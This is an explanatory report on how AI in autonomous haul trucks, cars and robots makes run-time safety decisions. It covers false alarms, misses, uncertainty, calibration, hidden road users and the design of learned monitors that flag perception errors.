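# Run-time safety decisions by AI in autonomous vehicles and machinery: false alarms, unforeseen situations and the cost of retraining

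## What a run-time safety decision is

A run-time safety decision is a choice that a machine's control system makes, based on risk, while the machine is working. The system can continue the task, restrict it, stop it or hand it over to a person. For example, the laser scanner on a driverless haul truck in an open-pit mine may detect a shape in a cloud of dust on the road ahead. The shape may be only dust, or it may be a rock or a person on foot, and the control system has a few seconds to decide whether to carry on, slow down or stop. In Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), Jagath Samaraweera, a consultant for the manufacturer's driverless haulage system, recalls nearly 200 stops a day for dust. He says that machine learning, which fits a model to examples instead of using rules written by a programmer, ended these stops, and that the trucks no longer even slow down for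 dust. This vendor's account doesn't specify whether the nearly 200 stops were for one truck or a fleet, and it gives no figure for how often trucks drive on when something really is in the dust.

Driverless machines are now common enough for both errors to matter. Komatsu, which brought driverless haulage to market in 2008, commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in April 2026, a machine with a 290-tonne payload at Nevada Gold Mines (Komatsu, 2026). GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 trucks from all makers on surface mines in July, 3,843 of them in China. The total includes trucks that are merely ready for driverless running. Waymo, the largest American operator on public roads, had roughly 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.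 Not all of these machines make learned safety decisions. Applied Intuition, which sells a rival system, says in *How Do Autonomous Haul Trucks ‘See’?* (2026) that many existing systems follow satellite waypoints with no real perception on board.

### From a shape in the dust to an action

The truck's scanner is a lidar, which fires laser pulses and turns their echoes into a cloud of 3D points. Caterpillar's has 64 lasers, fires more than a million times a second and scans a full circle ten times a second. Dust also returns echoes, and a single pulse can return several. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes a large dump truck that runs Autoware, an open-source driving system originally built for public roads. When the truck's lidar kept only the strongest echo of each pulse, nearby dust dominated the cloud. When it kept the last echo, the cloud retained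 more of the ground and the objects behind the dust, so the sensor setting affected the decision before any model ran.

Software turns the points into a state estimate, which covers what is ground, what is an object, where each object is and how it moves. On the dump truck, the software separates ground from everything else, removes dust, and then looks for objects. The dust filter removes false objects by deleting weak points above ground. In one test, a vehicle raised a dense cloud, and the points with an intensity of 1 or lower were mostly dust or ground that the dust obscured, while traffic cones and a mannequin behind the cloud gave stronger echoes. Otsuki and colleagues show this in pictures and give no error counts. Applied Intuition notes that some materials absorb so much laser light that the system can fail to register them as obstacles. A filter for weak echoes might therefore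 delete a dark object along with the dust, and a test with cones and one mannequin doesn't rule that out.

The system then judges the risk, which depends as much on the truck as on the shape. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the truck needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. For illustration, a truck moving at 10 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, needs 30 metres. At half the speed it needs under 9. The same uncertain shape 25 metres ahead is therefore an emergency at the higher speed, while at the lower speed the system has time to check again before braking.

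A threshold then turns the judgement into a yes or no. If a model gives the shape a score of 0.3 for being a person, a threshold of 0.2 stops the truck and a threshold of 0.5 lets it drive on. No threshold eliminates both false detections and missed ones. *HALO* (2025), a safety design for a driverless racing car, found that a middle threshold for its obstacle detection made both errors rarer, but either could still occur.

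The action can be milder than a stop. Caterpillar's trucks, for example, can also slow down or sound the horn. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that a vehicle whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, because it may be able to identify the object from there. Applied Intuition says that most existing autonomous systems respond to uncertainty more crudely, with a hard stop.

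Stopping is attractive because standing still is usually a safe state, a condition in which the machine's risk is acceptable. But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that emergency braking may be unsafe for a car on a highway. Caterpillar says a truck that halts at a rut on the soft, snowy roads of the Canadian oil sands can get stuck. Stops also reduce availability, the share of time or tasks in which the machine can work. If all 200 daily dust stops fell on one truck and each lasted a minute, that truck would lose more than three hours a day.

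Finally, the truck logs what happened. Ferreira and colleagues write that companies commonly store large numbers of frames from working machines for people or other models to label later and for engineers to use in retraining. Logging alone does not change the next decision. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) separate running a model from training it in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots. They write that new observations update the robot's estimate of its surroundings but not the model's parameters, and that new parameters need validation before release. A truck with a fixed model that wrongly stops for a dust cloud in the morning is liable to stop for a similar one in the afternoon, even if it logged the first stop.

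### What a learned component may be doing

Detecting the hazard is the most familiar job. A standard lidar model in Autoware recognises cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. That suits a city street, but a building site also has excavators, cones, rocks and banks of earth. In either place, a detector only identifies and locates objects, and doesn't decide whether the truck may proceed.

A run-time safety decision requires an assessment of the task's risk, which engineers can write as rules or train as a separate model. Otsuki and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a vehicle that may be able to cross a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. What a vehicle can safely cross also depends on its shape, motion and load, so engineers can't mark it permanently on a map. Applied Intuition uses machine learning for much of this assessment. Its planner compares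 thousands of possible paths using learned scores for safety and progress, and aims to steer around obstacles that would make an older system stop. The company's stated goal is to handle 99% of the scenarios its trucks meet, with separate measures for the rest.

A learned component may also act as a monitor, which watches a machine or one of its models and raises an alarm when it estimates that continuing is unsafe. On the haul truck, the detector searches the dust for people, and a monitor would estimate whether the detector's result is reliable, using its inputs, inner workings or outputs. The National Academies want every learned component to have a monitor of this kind for unfamiliar inputs, as well as a detector for departures from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a car meant only for freeways, by day and in good weather,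 that detector might use satellite positioning to locate the car and a camera to assess light and fog.

A fog detector that relies on learned vision will make mistakes. A monitor can catch some of them, but it will also make its own, including raising alarms when the detector was right.

### False detections and false alarms

Any component that judges safety can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For the truck in the dust they look like this:

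| | A person is in the truck's path | Only dust is in the truck's path |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm: the truck stops for the person | False alarm (false positive): the truck stops for dust |
| **No alarm** | Miss (false negative): the truck drives on towards the person | Correct pass: the truck drives on through the dust |

A false detection, in which a perception model detects an object that does not exist, does not always lead to a false alarm. If the phantom object is a rock well off the road, the truck has no reason to react and no alarm follows. But a false detection in the wrong place can do harm. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a tunnel test in which dust looked like a wall in the point cloud, and the vehicle kept trying to avoid the wall, which stayed a constant distance ahead. On a racing car, according to *HALO*,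 a phantom obstacle that lasts a fraction of a second may be enough to cause a swerve. The equivalent on public roads is phantom braking, when a car brakes with nothing in its way.

False alarms can also occur when perception is correct. The ruts in the oil sands were real, and a truck that stopped for them had detected the ground accurately but misclassified what it could drive over. Better detection would not have prevented the stop. Misses can also happen in either way. A truck may fail to detect a rock, or detect it and wrongly classify it as passable.

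Researchers who test monitors often score something narrower than the table above. Ferreira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it rejects an input on which the watched model is wrong. Their example of a harmless error is a model that mistakes a tree for a street lamp. A monitor that flags this mistake succeeds by their definition, but if the flag stops the vehicle in a safe situation, it is a false alarm in practice. A monitor's published score is therefore not a direct measure of needless stops on a site.

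The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that a component flags, so it depends on what counts as a case. If a harmless dust cloud stays in view for three seconds, or 30 sweeps of the lidar, and a detector flags three of those sweeps, the rate is 10% when each sweep is a case but 100% when the whole cloud is one case. The truck may have stopped once. Caterpillar's 200 stops a day are a count, not a false-alarm rate, since the company does not say how many dust clouds the trucks drove through without stopping.

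It can be hard to tell which box of the table a stop belongs in, because nobody sees what would have happened if the truck had driven on. Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that get round this by simulating the same driving scenario with and without a monitor, then counting the accidents the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. The simulator's accuracy limits the accuracy of these counts.

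### Written triggers and learned judgements

Industrial machines made run-time safety decisions long before they used machine learning. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams across the opening of a machine such as a press. The machine stops when any object breaks a beam, whether or not it is a hand. This is a safety function, meaning that its failure can immediately increase risk, and an engineer specifies its trigger in advance.

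A mobile robot can work in much the same way. Ferreira and colleagues start from the aim that a robot platform must not collide with a human, and turn it into a rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. Engineers can check this rule directly because the laser measures the obstacle distance that the rule uses.

The rule's weakness is that it applies to any object. An emergency braking system in a car may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two. Stopping for everything would keep the pedestrian safe but greatly reduce the vehicle's availability. A camera image contains the difference, but only as a grid of colour values, and no one has written a rule that identifies a person from those values across all the clothes, postures and lighting that a vehicle will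 meet. Designers use machine learning because it doesn't require them to write such a rule, and they can collect thousands of pictures of people to train it.

Not every part of the problem requires machine learning. Caterpillar credits machine learning with solving its dust problem, but Otsuki and colleagues filter dust with a fixed limit on echo strength. Fixed limits work poorly when different categories give overlapping measurements. On rough ground, Autoware's standard ground filter mistook bumps for obstacles under one group of settings and small rocks for ground under another.

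A learned component has no written condition that determines when it acts. According to the National Academies, its specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of sensor readings. An inspector can check whether a light curtain stops the press whenever something breaks a beam. For a person detector, the inspector would need to know whether it responds correctly to people who appear in none of its training examples, and testing can show this only for the people in the test.

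Safety engineers also work with far smaller error rates than machine learning usually achieves. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, cite a dangerous-failure rate of around one in a billion hours for the most critical systems, or one failure in about 114,000 years of operation. They contrast this with the 99% accuracy considered excellent for an ordinary AI model. At ten lidar sweeps a second, a model that is right on 99% of sweeps makes 360 errors an hour. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most of these errors endanger nobody and software can wait for several sweeps to agree. But the gap is wide enough to explain why safety standards had not recommended AI techniques for safety-critical systems when the paper was written.

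Ferreira and colleagues consider conventional monitors indispensable even on machines that use learning, so a truck might keep the laser rule underneath its learned detector. But the laser rule stops the truck in dust, which is the problem the learned detector was meant to solve. The truck can keep moving only if another component first removes the dust from the laser's data, and the safety of a person behind the dust then depends on that component too.

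## Uncertainty about the machine's state and its surroundings

The truck in the dust relies on estimates of its own position and speed and of what lies ahead. Any of these estimates can be wrong, and a sensible decision depends on how wrong they are likely to be.

Some errors concern the machine itself. If a robot tracks its position by adding up its own movements, its estimate drifts, and in a corridor without landmarks it can't correct the drift. Load and grip are harder to estimate because a camera doesn't measure them. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. On a slippery road that halves its braking deceleration, a truck needs twice the braking distance, even if its position and speed estimates are exact. Estimates also go out of date, because a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels a metre between lidar sweeps.

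Other errors concern what is around the machine. Even lidar's direct measurements of distance can jump. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) explains that a laser beam is a narrow cone, and that when it touches two surfaces the sensor may report the distance to either. A beam that grazes a rock could give the distance to the rock on one sweep and to the bank behind it on the next. Other people's actions are even less certain, because no sensor measures whether a driver at a junction intends to turn.

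Sensors cannot detect everything around them. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a roadside lidar 1.5 metres above the ground had a blind zone of 3.24 metres around its base, and a car cast a "shadow" about 10 metres long in which the sensor received no echoes from the ground. Raising the sensor to 2.5 metres shortened the shadow to 4.6 metres but widened the blind zone to 5.4 metres.

### Noise and missing knowledge

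Engineers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of what a system observes, and epistemic uncertainty as the inadequacy of the models that interpret it. Jitter in a lidar's distance readings is aleatoric, while a detector's uncertainty about a person lying down is epistemic if none of its training images showed one. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), more information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

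These two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Averaging several noisy readings of the same rock gives a better estimate of its distance. Several pictures of the person lying down may not help at all, because the detector can make the same mistake on each one until it is trained on different data.

In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that they have no universally accepted definition. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that bias in a model can make widely used methods overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. A machine that relies on such a method could treat its lack of knowledge as sensor noise and keep taking readings that don't help. Burton and McDermid also describe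 ontological uncertainty, where something relevant is completely missing from a model, as with the unforeseen situations covered later.

### Updating a belief

A belief here is a list of possible states with a probability for each. A Bayes filter updates it by repeating two steps. It first predicts how each state will change before the next measurement, which usually spreads the probabilities out. It then multiplies each state's predicted probability by the likelihood of the new measurement in that state, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

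Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, use this method to estimate whether another vehicle at a junction will go straight, turn left or turn right. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities before a measurement are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The vehicle then slows down, which has a likelihood of 0.2 if it is going straight and 0.6 if it is turning either way. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.12, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by that total gives 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, so a left turn is now the most likely.

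The same method makes distance estimates more precise. Two independent readings of the distance to a stationary object, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, combine into an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. But if dust makes both readings too long, their errors aren't independent, and the filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks even though the estimated distance is wrong.

### From a belief to a braking distance

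Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, in the simplest case by multiplying them. Suppose hitting a person has a severity of 1,000 and hitting an empty cardboard box has a severity of 1. A 1% chance of hitting a person is then a risk of 10 and a 50% chance of hitting the box is a risk of 0.5, so the truck should brake for the possible person even though the box is more likely.

A truck moving at 10 metres a second might have a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. It travels 5 metres before the brakes act and 10 more while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop. Its lidar measures an object at 18 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve and the truck has no other information about the distance, the 15-metre mark is 1.5 standard deviations below the reading, and the probability that the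 object is inside the stopping distance is 6.7%.

To keep that probability to 0.1%, the truck needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, so it has to brake when the reading is 21.2 metres. Dust then doubles the standard deviation to 4 metres. The designer can either enlarge the margin, so that the truck brakes at 27.4 metres, or leave it unchanged. The last row of the table shows what happens with a harmless object 24 metres away, such as a vehicle that will have left the road before the truck arrives.

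| | Clear air | Dust, larger margin | Dust, same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck brakes at a reading of | 21.2 m | 27.4 m | 21.2 m |
| Chance that an object with this reading is inside 15 m | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Chance that one reading triggers braking for the harmless object | 8% | 80% | 24% |

The extra uncertainty causes more false alarms if the truck uses the larger margin. Keeping the margin unchanged causes more misses and also triples the false alarms, because noisier readings fall below 21.2 metres more often. The truck could instead slow down to 5 metres a second. It can then stop in 5 metres, so even in the dust it can wait until the reading falls to 17.4 metres before braking.

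These probabilities leave out the severity of a collision. If the object is really 14 metres away when the truck starts to react, the truck hits it at about 3 metres a second. If it is 10 metres away, the truck hits it at about 7 metres a second, with five times the energy. A full calculation would weight the probability of each distance by the harm the resulting collision would cause.

### Objects the sensors cannot see

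A margin of this kind needs a sensor reading, so it can't account for a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which another vehicle hid a car or cyclist from a Waymo car. Injuries were minor, and the official reports assign no blame.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 metres a second while its view ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. A planner that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and couldn't stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. Adding a safety filter, which assumes that a car could be hidden there, prevented the collision. But the filter triggered emergency braking even when the road was empty, after which the car accelerated until the filter restricted it again. Another planner, which accounted for the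 hidden area from the start, slowed down early and didn't need emergency braking. The simulation assumed perfect detection of everything in view.

Slowing early for road users who may be hidden also slows the vehicle when nobody is there. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by inserting hidden road users into recorded Waymo traffic. In 61 simulated tests, they found no manoeuvre that would avoid a pedestrian once the pedestrian came into view, although an earlier response would have worked. A basic planner, which reacts only to the traffic it can see, hit the pedestrian every time. When the simulator made the obstructions transparent, the same planner hit the pedestrian in only 7.2% of cases. A slower version of the planner cut collisions to 11.6% with the pedestrian still hidden, but with no pedestrian present it covered 23.9 metres in four seconds instead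 of 40.9. Ma and colleagues selected these tests for their difficulty, so the collision rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

### Confidence that does not match results

A detector usually attaches a confidence score to each object it reports. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. If a badly calibrated detector gives a score of 0.3 to objects that turn out to be people 60% of the time, a truck that stops only for scores above 0.5 will not stop for these objects, even though each is more likely than not to be a person.

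The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort detections into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections. If a detector assigns 0.9 confidence to every detection but only 60% are correct, the error is 0.3.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares five detectors trained only on clear daytime images. The error of one, DETR, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, while three versions of another, YOLO, stayed below 0.03 in every condition. This measure covers only the objects a model reports, so it leaves out missed objects, which have no score to check. The newest YOLO version found 55% of the labelled people in clear daytime images and 36% at night. The clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets,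 so weather may not explain the whole drop.

Engineers can correct a model's confidence scores after training without changing the model, for example by rescaling them to match how often the model is correct on a set of test images. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) explain that this works poorly in heavy rain or snow because it applies the same correction to every input, however unfamiliar. Their alternative varies the correction according to how closely the model's internal description of an object resembles those of objects it detected correctly in training. It outperformed the standard corrections in both familiar and changed conditions. However, correcting the scores doesn't recover objects the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test on foggy street images in which a correction improved calibration, but the fog still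 made the detector worse at locating objects.

### How errors reach the plan

The detector passes its results to software that predicts how objects will move, and the planner relies on those predictions. Burton and McDermid warn that uncertainty can accumulate along such a chain and cause sudden changes in behaviour. The junction software that Xu and colleagues built therefore passes on each estimate with its uncertainty. It calculates the probability of a collision as 1 − Φ(*d*/*σ*), where *d* is the expected gap between the vehicles at their closest, *σ* is the combined standard deviation of their positions along the line between them, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A gap of 3 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres gives 6.7%, as in the braking example. If the probability exceeds 1%, the software restricts the car to a part of its lane that the other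 vehicle is not expected to cross.

The full system had no collisions in 100 simulated crossings. There were 29 collisions when random guesses replaced the estimated intentions, 9 when the system predicted that the other vehicle would continue in a straight line, and 5 when it treated both vehicles' positions as almost exactly known. The random guesses were wrong two times in three, so the 29 collisions reflect bad information as well as ignoring uncertainty. Zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

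The method's weakness is that it calculates the danger only for the other vehicle's most likely manoeuvre. If the vehicle has a 55% chance of going straight harmlessly and a 45% chance of turning into the car's path, the software checks only the straight path. Xu and colleagues expect the position uncertainty to grow when two intentions are this close, which would make the car more careful. Although their own rule can leave out an unlikely but dangerous intention entirely, they reject averaging over the intentions because an average can understate such a danger.

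A short gap in perception can also delay braking after the gap ends. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. Keeping the vehicle in the controller's belief state during the gap, with growing uncertainty, might have avoided some of that delay.

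Accurate perception doesn't guarantee a safe plan. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Adding a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed road scenes raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. The paper's diagnosis is that the models can detect a hazard without acting on it.

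A safety margin covers only the errors it takes into account. In a drone experiment reported in *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (2026), a margin for position error cut collisions with branches from 38.2% to 21.1% at one noise level. Collisions still rose as the noise increased, because the planner used the same faulty position and the margin applied only to observed obstacles.

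### When caution immobilises the machine

If safety margins keep growing, a machine eventually has no path it is allowed to take. Xu and colleagues also tested a planner whose required clearance from the other vehicle grew with the uncertainty. The clearance sometimes exceeded the width of the lane, which left no permitted path. The planner completed 58 of 100 crossings, collided in 10 and got stuck in 32. Its caution contributed to the collisions, because it repeated its last workable command when it found no path. In *DUGM-R* (2026), which tested robots among pedestrians, the planner with the fewest collisions ran out of time in 61.1% of runs and reached its goal in only 35.6%.

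Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested how a simulated robot performs when its software reports too much or too little uncertainty about the robot's position and about where pedestrians will go. The robot travelled 36 metres along a featureless corridor among pedestrians, at least 100 times per setting. The table gives the results for the most crowded corridor. Contact means the robot was within 0.8 metres of a person, and the last three columns are averages over the runs that reached the goal.

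| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Reached goal | Travel time | Predicted collision risk | Share of time in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Too low | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too low | Too high | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Too high | Too low | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too high | Too high | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

Overstating only the uncertainty about pedestrians made the robot slower and more successful. Overstating both made it faster again, and it reached its goal far less often. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose the software estimates that a person is directly ahead, and the robot would hit anyone within 0.8 metres to either side of that line. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the calculated chance of contact is 95%. With 4 metres, it falls to 16% because the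 probability is spread over a wider area, and a planner that relies only on this figure will drive on.

Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because the settings that inflated the position uncertainty also control how the robot estimates its position and may have made those estimates worse. The predicted risk was well below the measured contact rate in all four settings, including those meant to overstate uncertainty. Adding uncertainty everywhere therefore does not reliably make a machine safe.

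### A risk model that includes the model's own failure

Dynamic risk assessment recalculates risk while a machine is working, using the latest evidence. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model for a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at short distances. The model includes the possibility that the neural network misreads a traffic sign, which can give a vehicle the wrong speed limit.

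The inputs are the sign reading, a flag for whether that reading is trustworthy, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance sensors. The flag comes from SafeML, a method that compares the colour values in the camera image with those in training images of the sign the network has identified. It measures the difference as a Wasserstein distance, roughly the least shifting needed to turn one set of values into the other. Random resampling then gives a p-value, which is low when a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. By the paper's formula, a p-value of 0.01 or less in any of the three colour channels marks the image as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data.

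A Bayesian network combines the inputs. This is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables feeding into it. The network gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", and each state has a recommended action. For critical ML failure, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

When speed and distance were acceptable and there was no flag, the network's probability was 42.47% for "fully safe" and 4.07% for "critical ML failure". With the flag, "fully safe" fell to 2.42% and "critical ML failure" rose to 54.08%, enough to trigger the fallback. Without SafeML, "fully safe" was still the most likely state for a vehicle that was over the real speed limit but under the misread one.

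The flag also made errors. It marked two correctly read signs as unreliable, and the network recommended the fallback for both. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call these false alarms non-disruptive, but they didn't measure the effect on gaps or traffic. They also report that the flag occasionally misses a misread sign, and the network then accepts the wrong speed limit as before. The tests concentrated on misread signs, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary images, and a dark image can look unusual and still be read correctly.

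The whole evaluation was a simulation with fixed distances and sensor settings, and it didn't measure collisions. The 54.08% figure follows from the probabilities built into the network, and the researchers didn't compare it with how often a flagged reading led to danger.

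## How learned monitors judge whether it is safe to continue

Like the platoon's sign flag, nearly all monitors calculate a score *s*(*x*) from some input *x* and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold *δ*. They differ mainly in their input, which determines the dangers they can detect.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types. An ODD monitor checks whether the machine is in the conditions its designers specified. An OOD monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that this particular model is giving a wrong answer, even when the input is ordinary. The scheme leaves out forecasters, which predict whether the machine is about to break a safety limit.

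A traffic-sign detector for European cars shows why the types of monitor can give different results. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). A European sign under snow might be inside the ODD but missing from the training images. The detector can also misread a clean European sign of a kind that was common in training, and only an OMS monitor is designed to catch that error. Usage varies, and the 2025 paper also counts detecting departures from the ODD as OOD detection.

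### Rule checks on operating conditions

An ODD monitor often reads sensors other than the one that feeds the model, such as satellite positioning or a rain sensor. Engineers set a permitted range for each condition, and the monitor raises an alarm if any measured value falls outside its range. For a driverless truck, the rules might require a speed of at most 80 km/h, visibility of at least 100 metres and no heavy snow. Engineers can verify such rules directly, as they can with a light curtain.

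*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through part of a safety case for trucks that drive themselves between depots. To detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD), a truck must classify the current conditions correctly and compare them with the permitted ones. Classification is the weak point, because the comparison is easy but heavy snowfall is hard to recognise. The paper suggests tracking how often trucks in service fail to detect it.

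After such a miss, the truck may drive on normally until something else fails. It then needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees it can perform one outside its ODD. The paper also warns of rapid switching near a boundary. If visibility in fog fluctuates around 100 metres, the truck could leave and re-enter its ODD many times a minute. One remedy is for the truck to stop driving when visibility falls to 100 metres and resume only when it reaches 150. Another is to act before the limit is reached. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict the vehicle while normal driving is still safe.

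Rules can also apply to the camera image. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) monitored a model that inspects welds on rear axles for Renault. They altered test images to find where the model's performance dropped sharply, and set limits on brightness and blur accordingly. An independent laboratory tested the checks on 11,000 images. They caught 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the defect, but 21% to 32% of the alarms were for images with little or no degradation. The laboratory scored the alarms against image quality, so the results don't show how often the model was wrong about the weld.

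### Inputs unlike the training data

An OOD monitor learns from the training data what is usual, so engineers don't have to list the permitted conditions. Dario and colleagues built one that calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixel values are. They fitted a curve to the spread of each property in the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor raises an alarm for image *x* if the value of any property *j*, written *m*ⱼ(*x*), falls outside the remaining range.

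Statistics of this kind can reveal a faulty camera or strange lighting, but according to Ferreira and colleagues, they are poor at detecting changes in what the image shows. A picture of an overturned truck, for example, can have ordinary brightness. An autoencoder is more likely to detect such changes. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because it learns to do this on the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The monitor's score is the squared difference between the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x̂*, written ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

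Both methods treat unfamiliar inputs as dangerous, which can be badly wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test in which a robot tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded 41% of the time. A detector that used the robot model's own image encoder flagged all of these runs, including the successes. With familiar boxes, it caught only 25% of the failures. This report later covers the harder question of whether OOD monitors can recognise scenes that nobody anticipated.

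### Signs that the model is wrong

OMS monitors read the model's inner workings or its outputs. Box monitors use activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. They work as follows:

1. Run the model on its training images and keep the activations for its correct detections.
2. Group similar activations, and record the lowest and highest value of each number in the group. These limits form a box.
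3. While the machine is working, raise an alarm if the activations for a new detection fall outside every box.

A wrong detection raises no alarm if its activations fall inside a box. The result also depends on which layer the engineers choose, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance for choosing it.

A simpler method is to raise an alarm when the model's confidence is below a limit. A classifier usually calculates confidence with the softmax formula, which turns the raw outputs *z* into shares that add up to 100%: *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Suppose a model distinguishes only people, trucks and cones, and its raw outputs for an image are 6, 1 and 1. Its confidence that the image shows a person is then 98.7%. If the image actually shows a cow, the model still has to divide 100% among the three categories, and it can give nearly all of it to one. Ferreira and colleagues write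 that confidence methods are promising for detecting unusual inputs but appear to do worse at detecting the model's errors.

Other monitors estimate uncertainty by obtaining several answers for the same image. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model *T* times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and uses the variance of the answers as the score: (1/*T*) Σ (*p*ₜ − *p̄*)², where *p̄* is their average. If five runs put the probability of a person at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the variance is 0.068. If all five give 0.1, the variance is zero and the monitor raises no alarm, even if a person is there.

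Consistency checks compare the model's outputs over time. One rule raises an alarm when the detector reports an object in one frame, loses it in the next and reports it again in the one after, because real objects don't disappear and reappear that quickly. The rule can't catch a detector that misses a person in every frame, because those outputs are consistent.

It is hard to say which of these methods works best. Ferreira and colleagues describe a comparison in which several of them performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers. Tests that run different types of monitor on the same images are therefore especially useful.

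### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues ran such a test with one ODD, one OOD and one OMS monitor. The task was to find the runway in an image showing the view from a landing aircraft. The images were synthetic and judged one at a time, and no vehicle acted on the results, so the numbers don't transfer directly to trucks or robots. The test is useful here because it measures, in the same units, how much danger each monitor removes and how much useful work it prevents.

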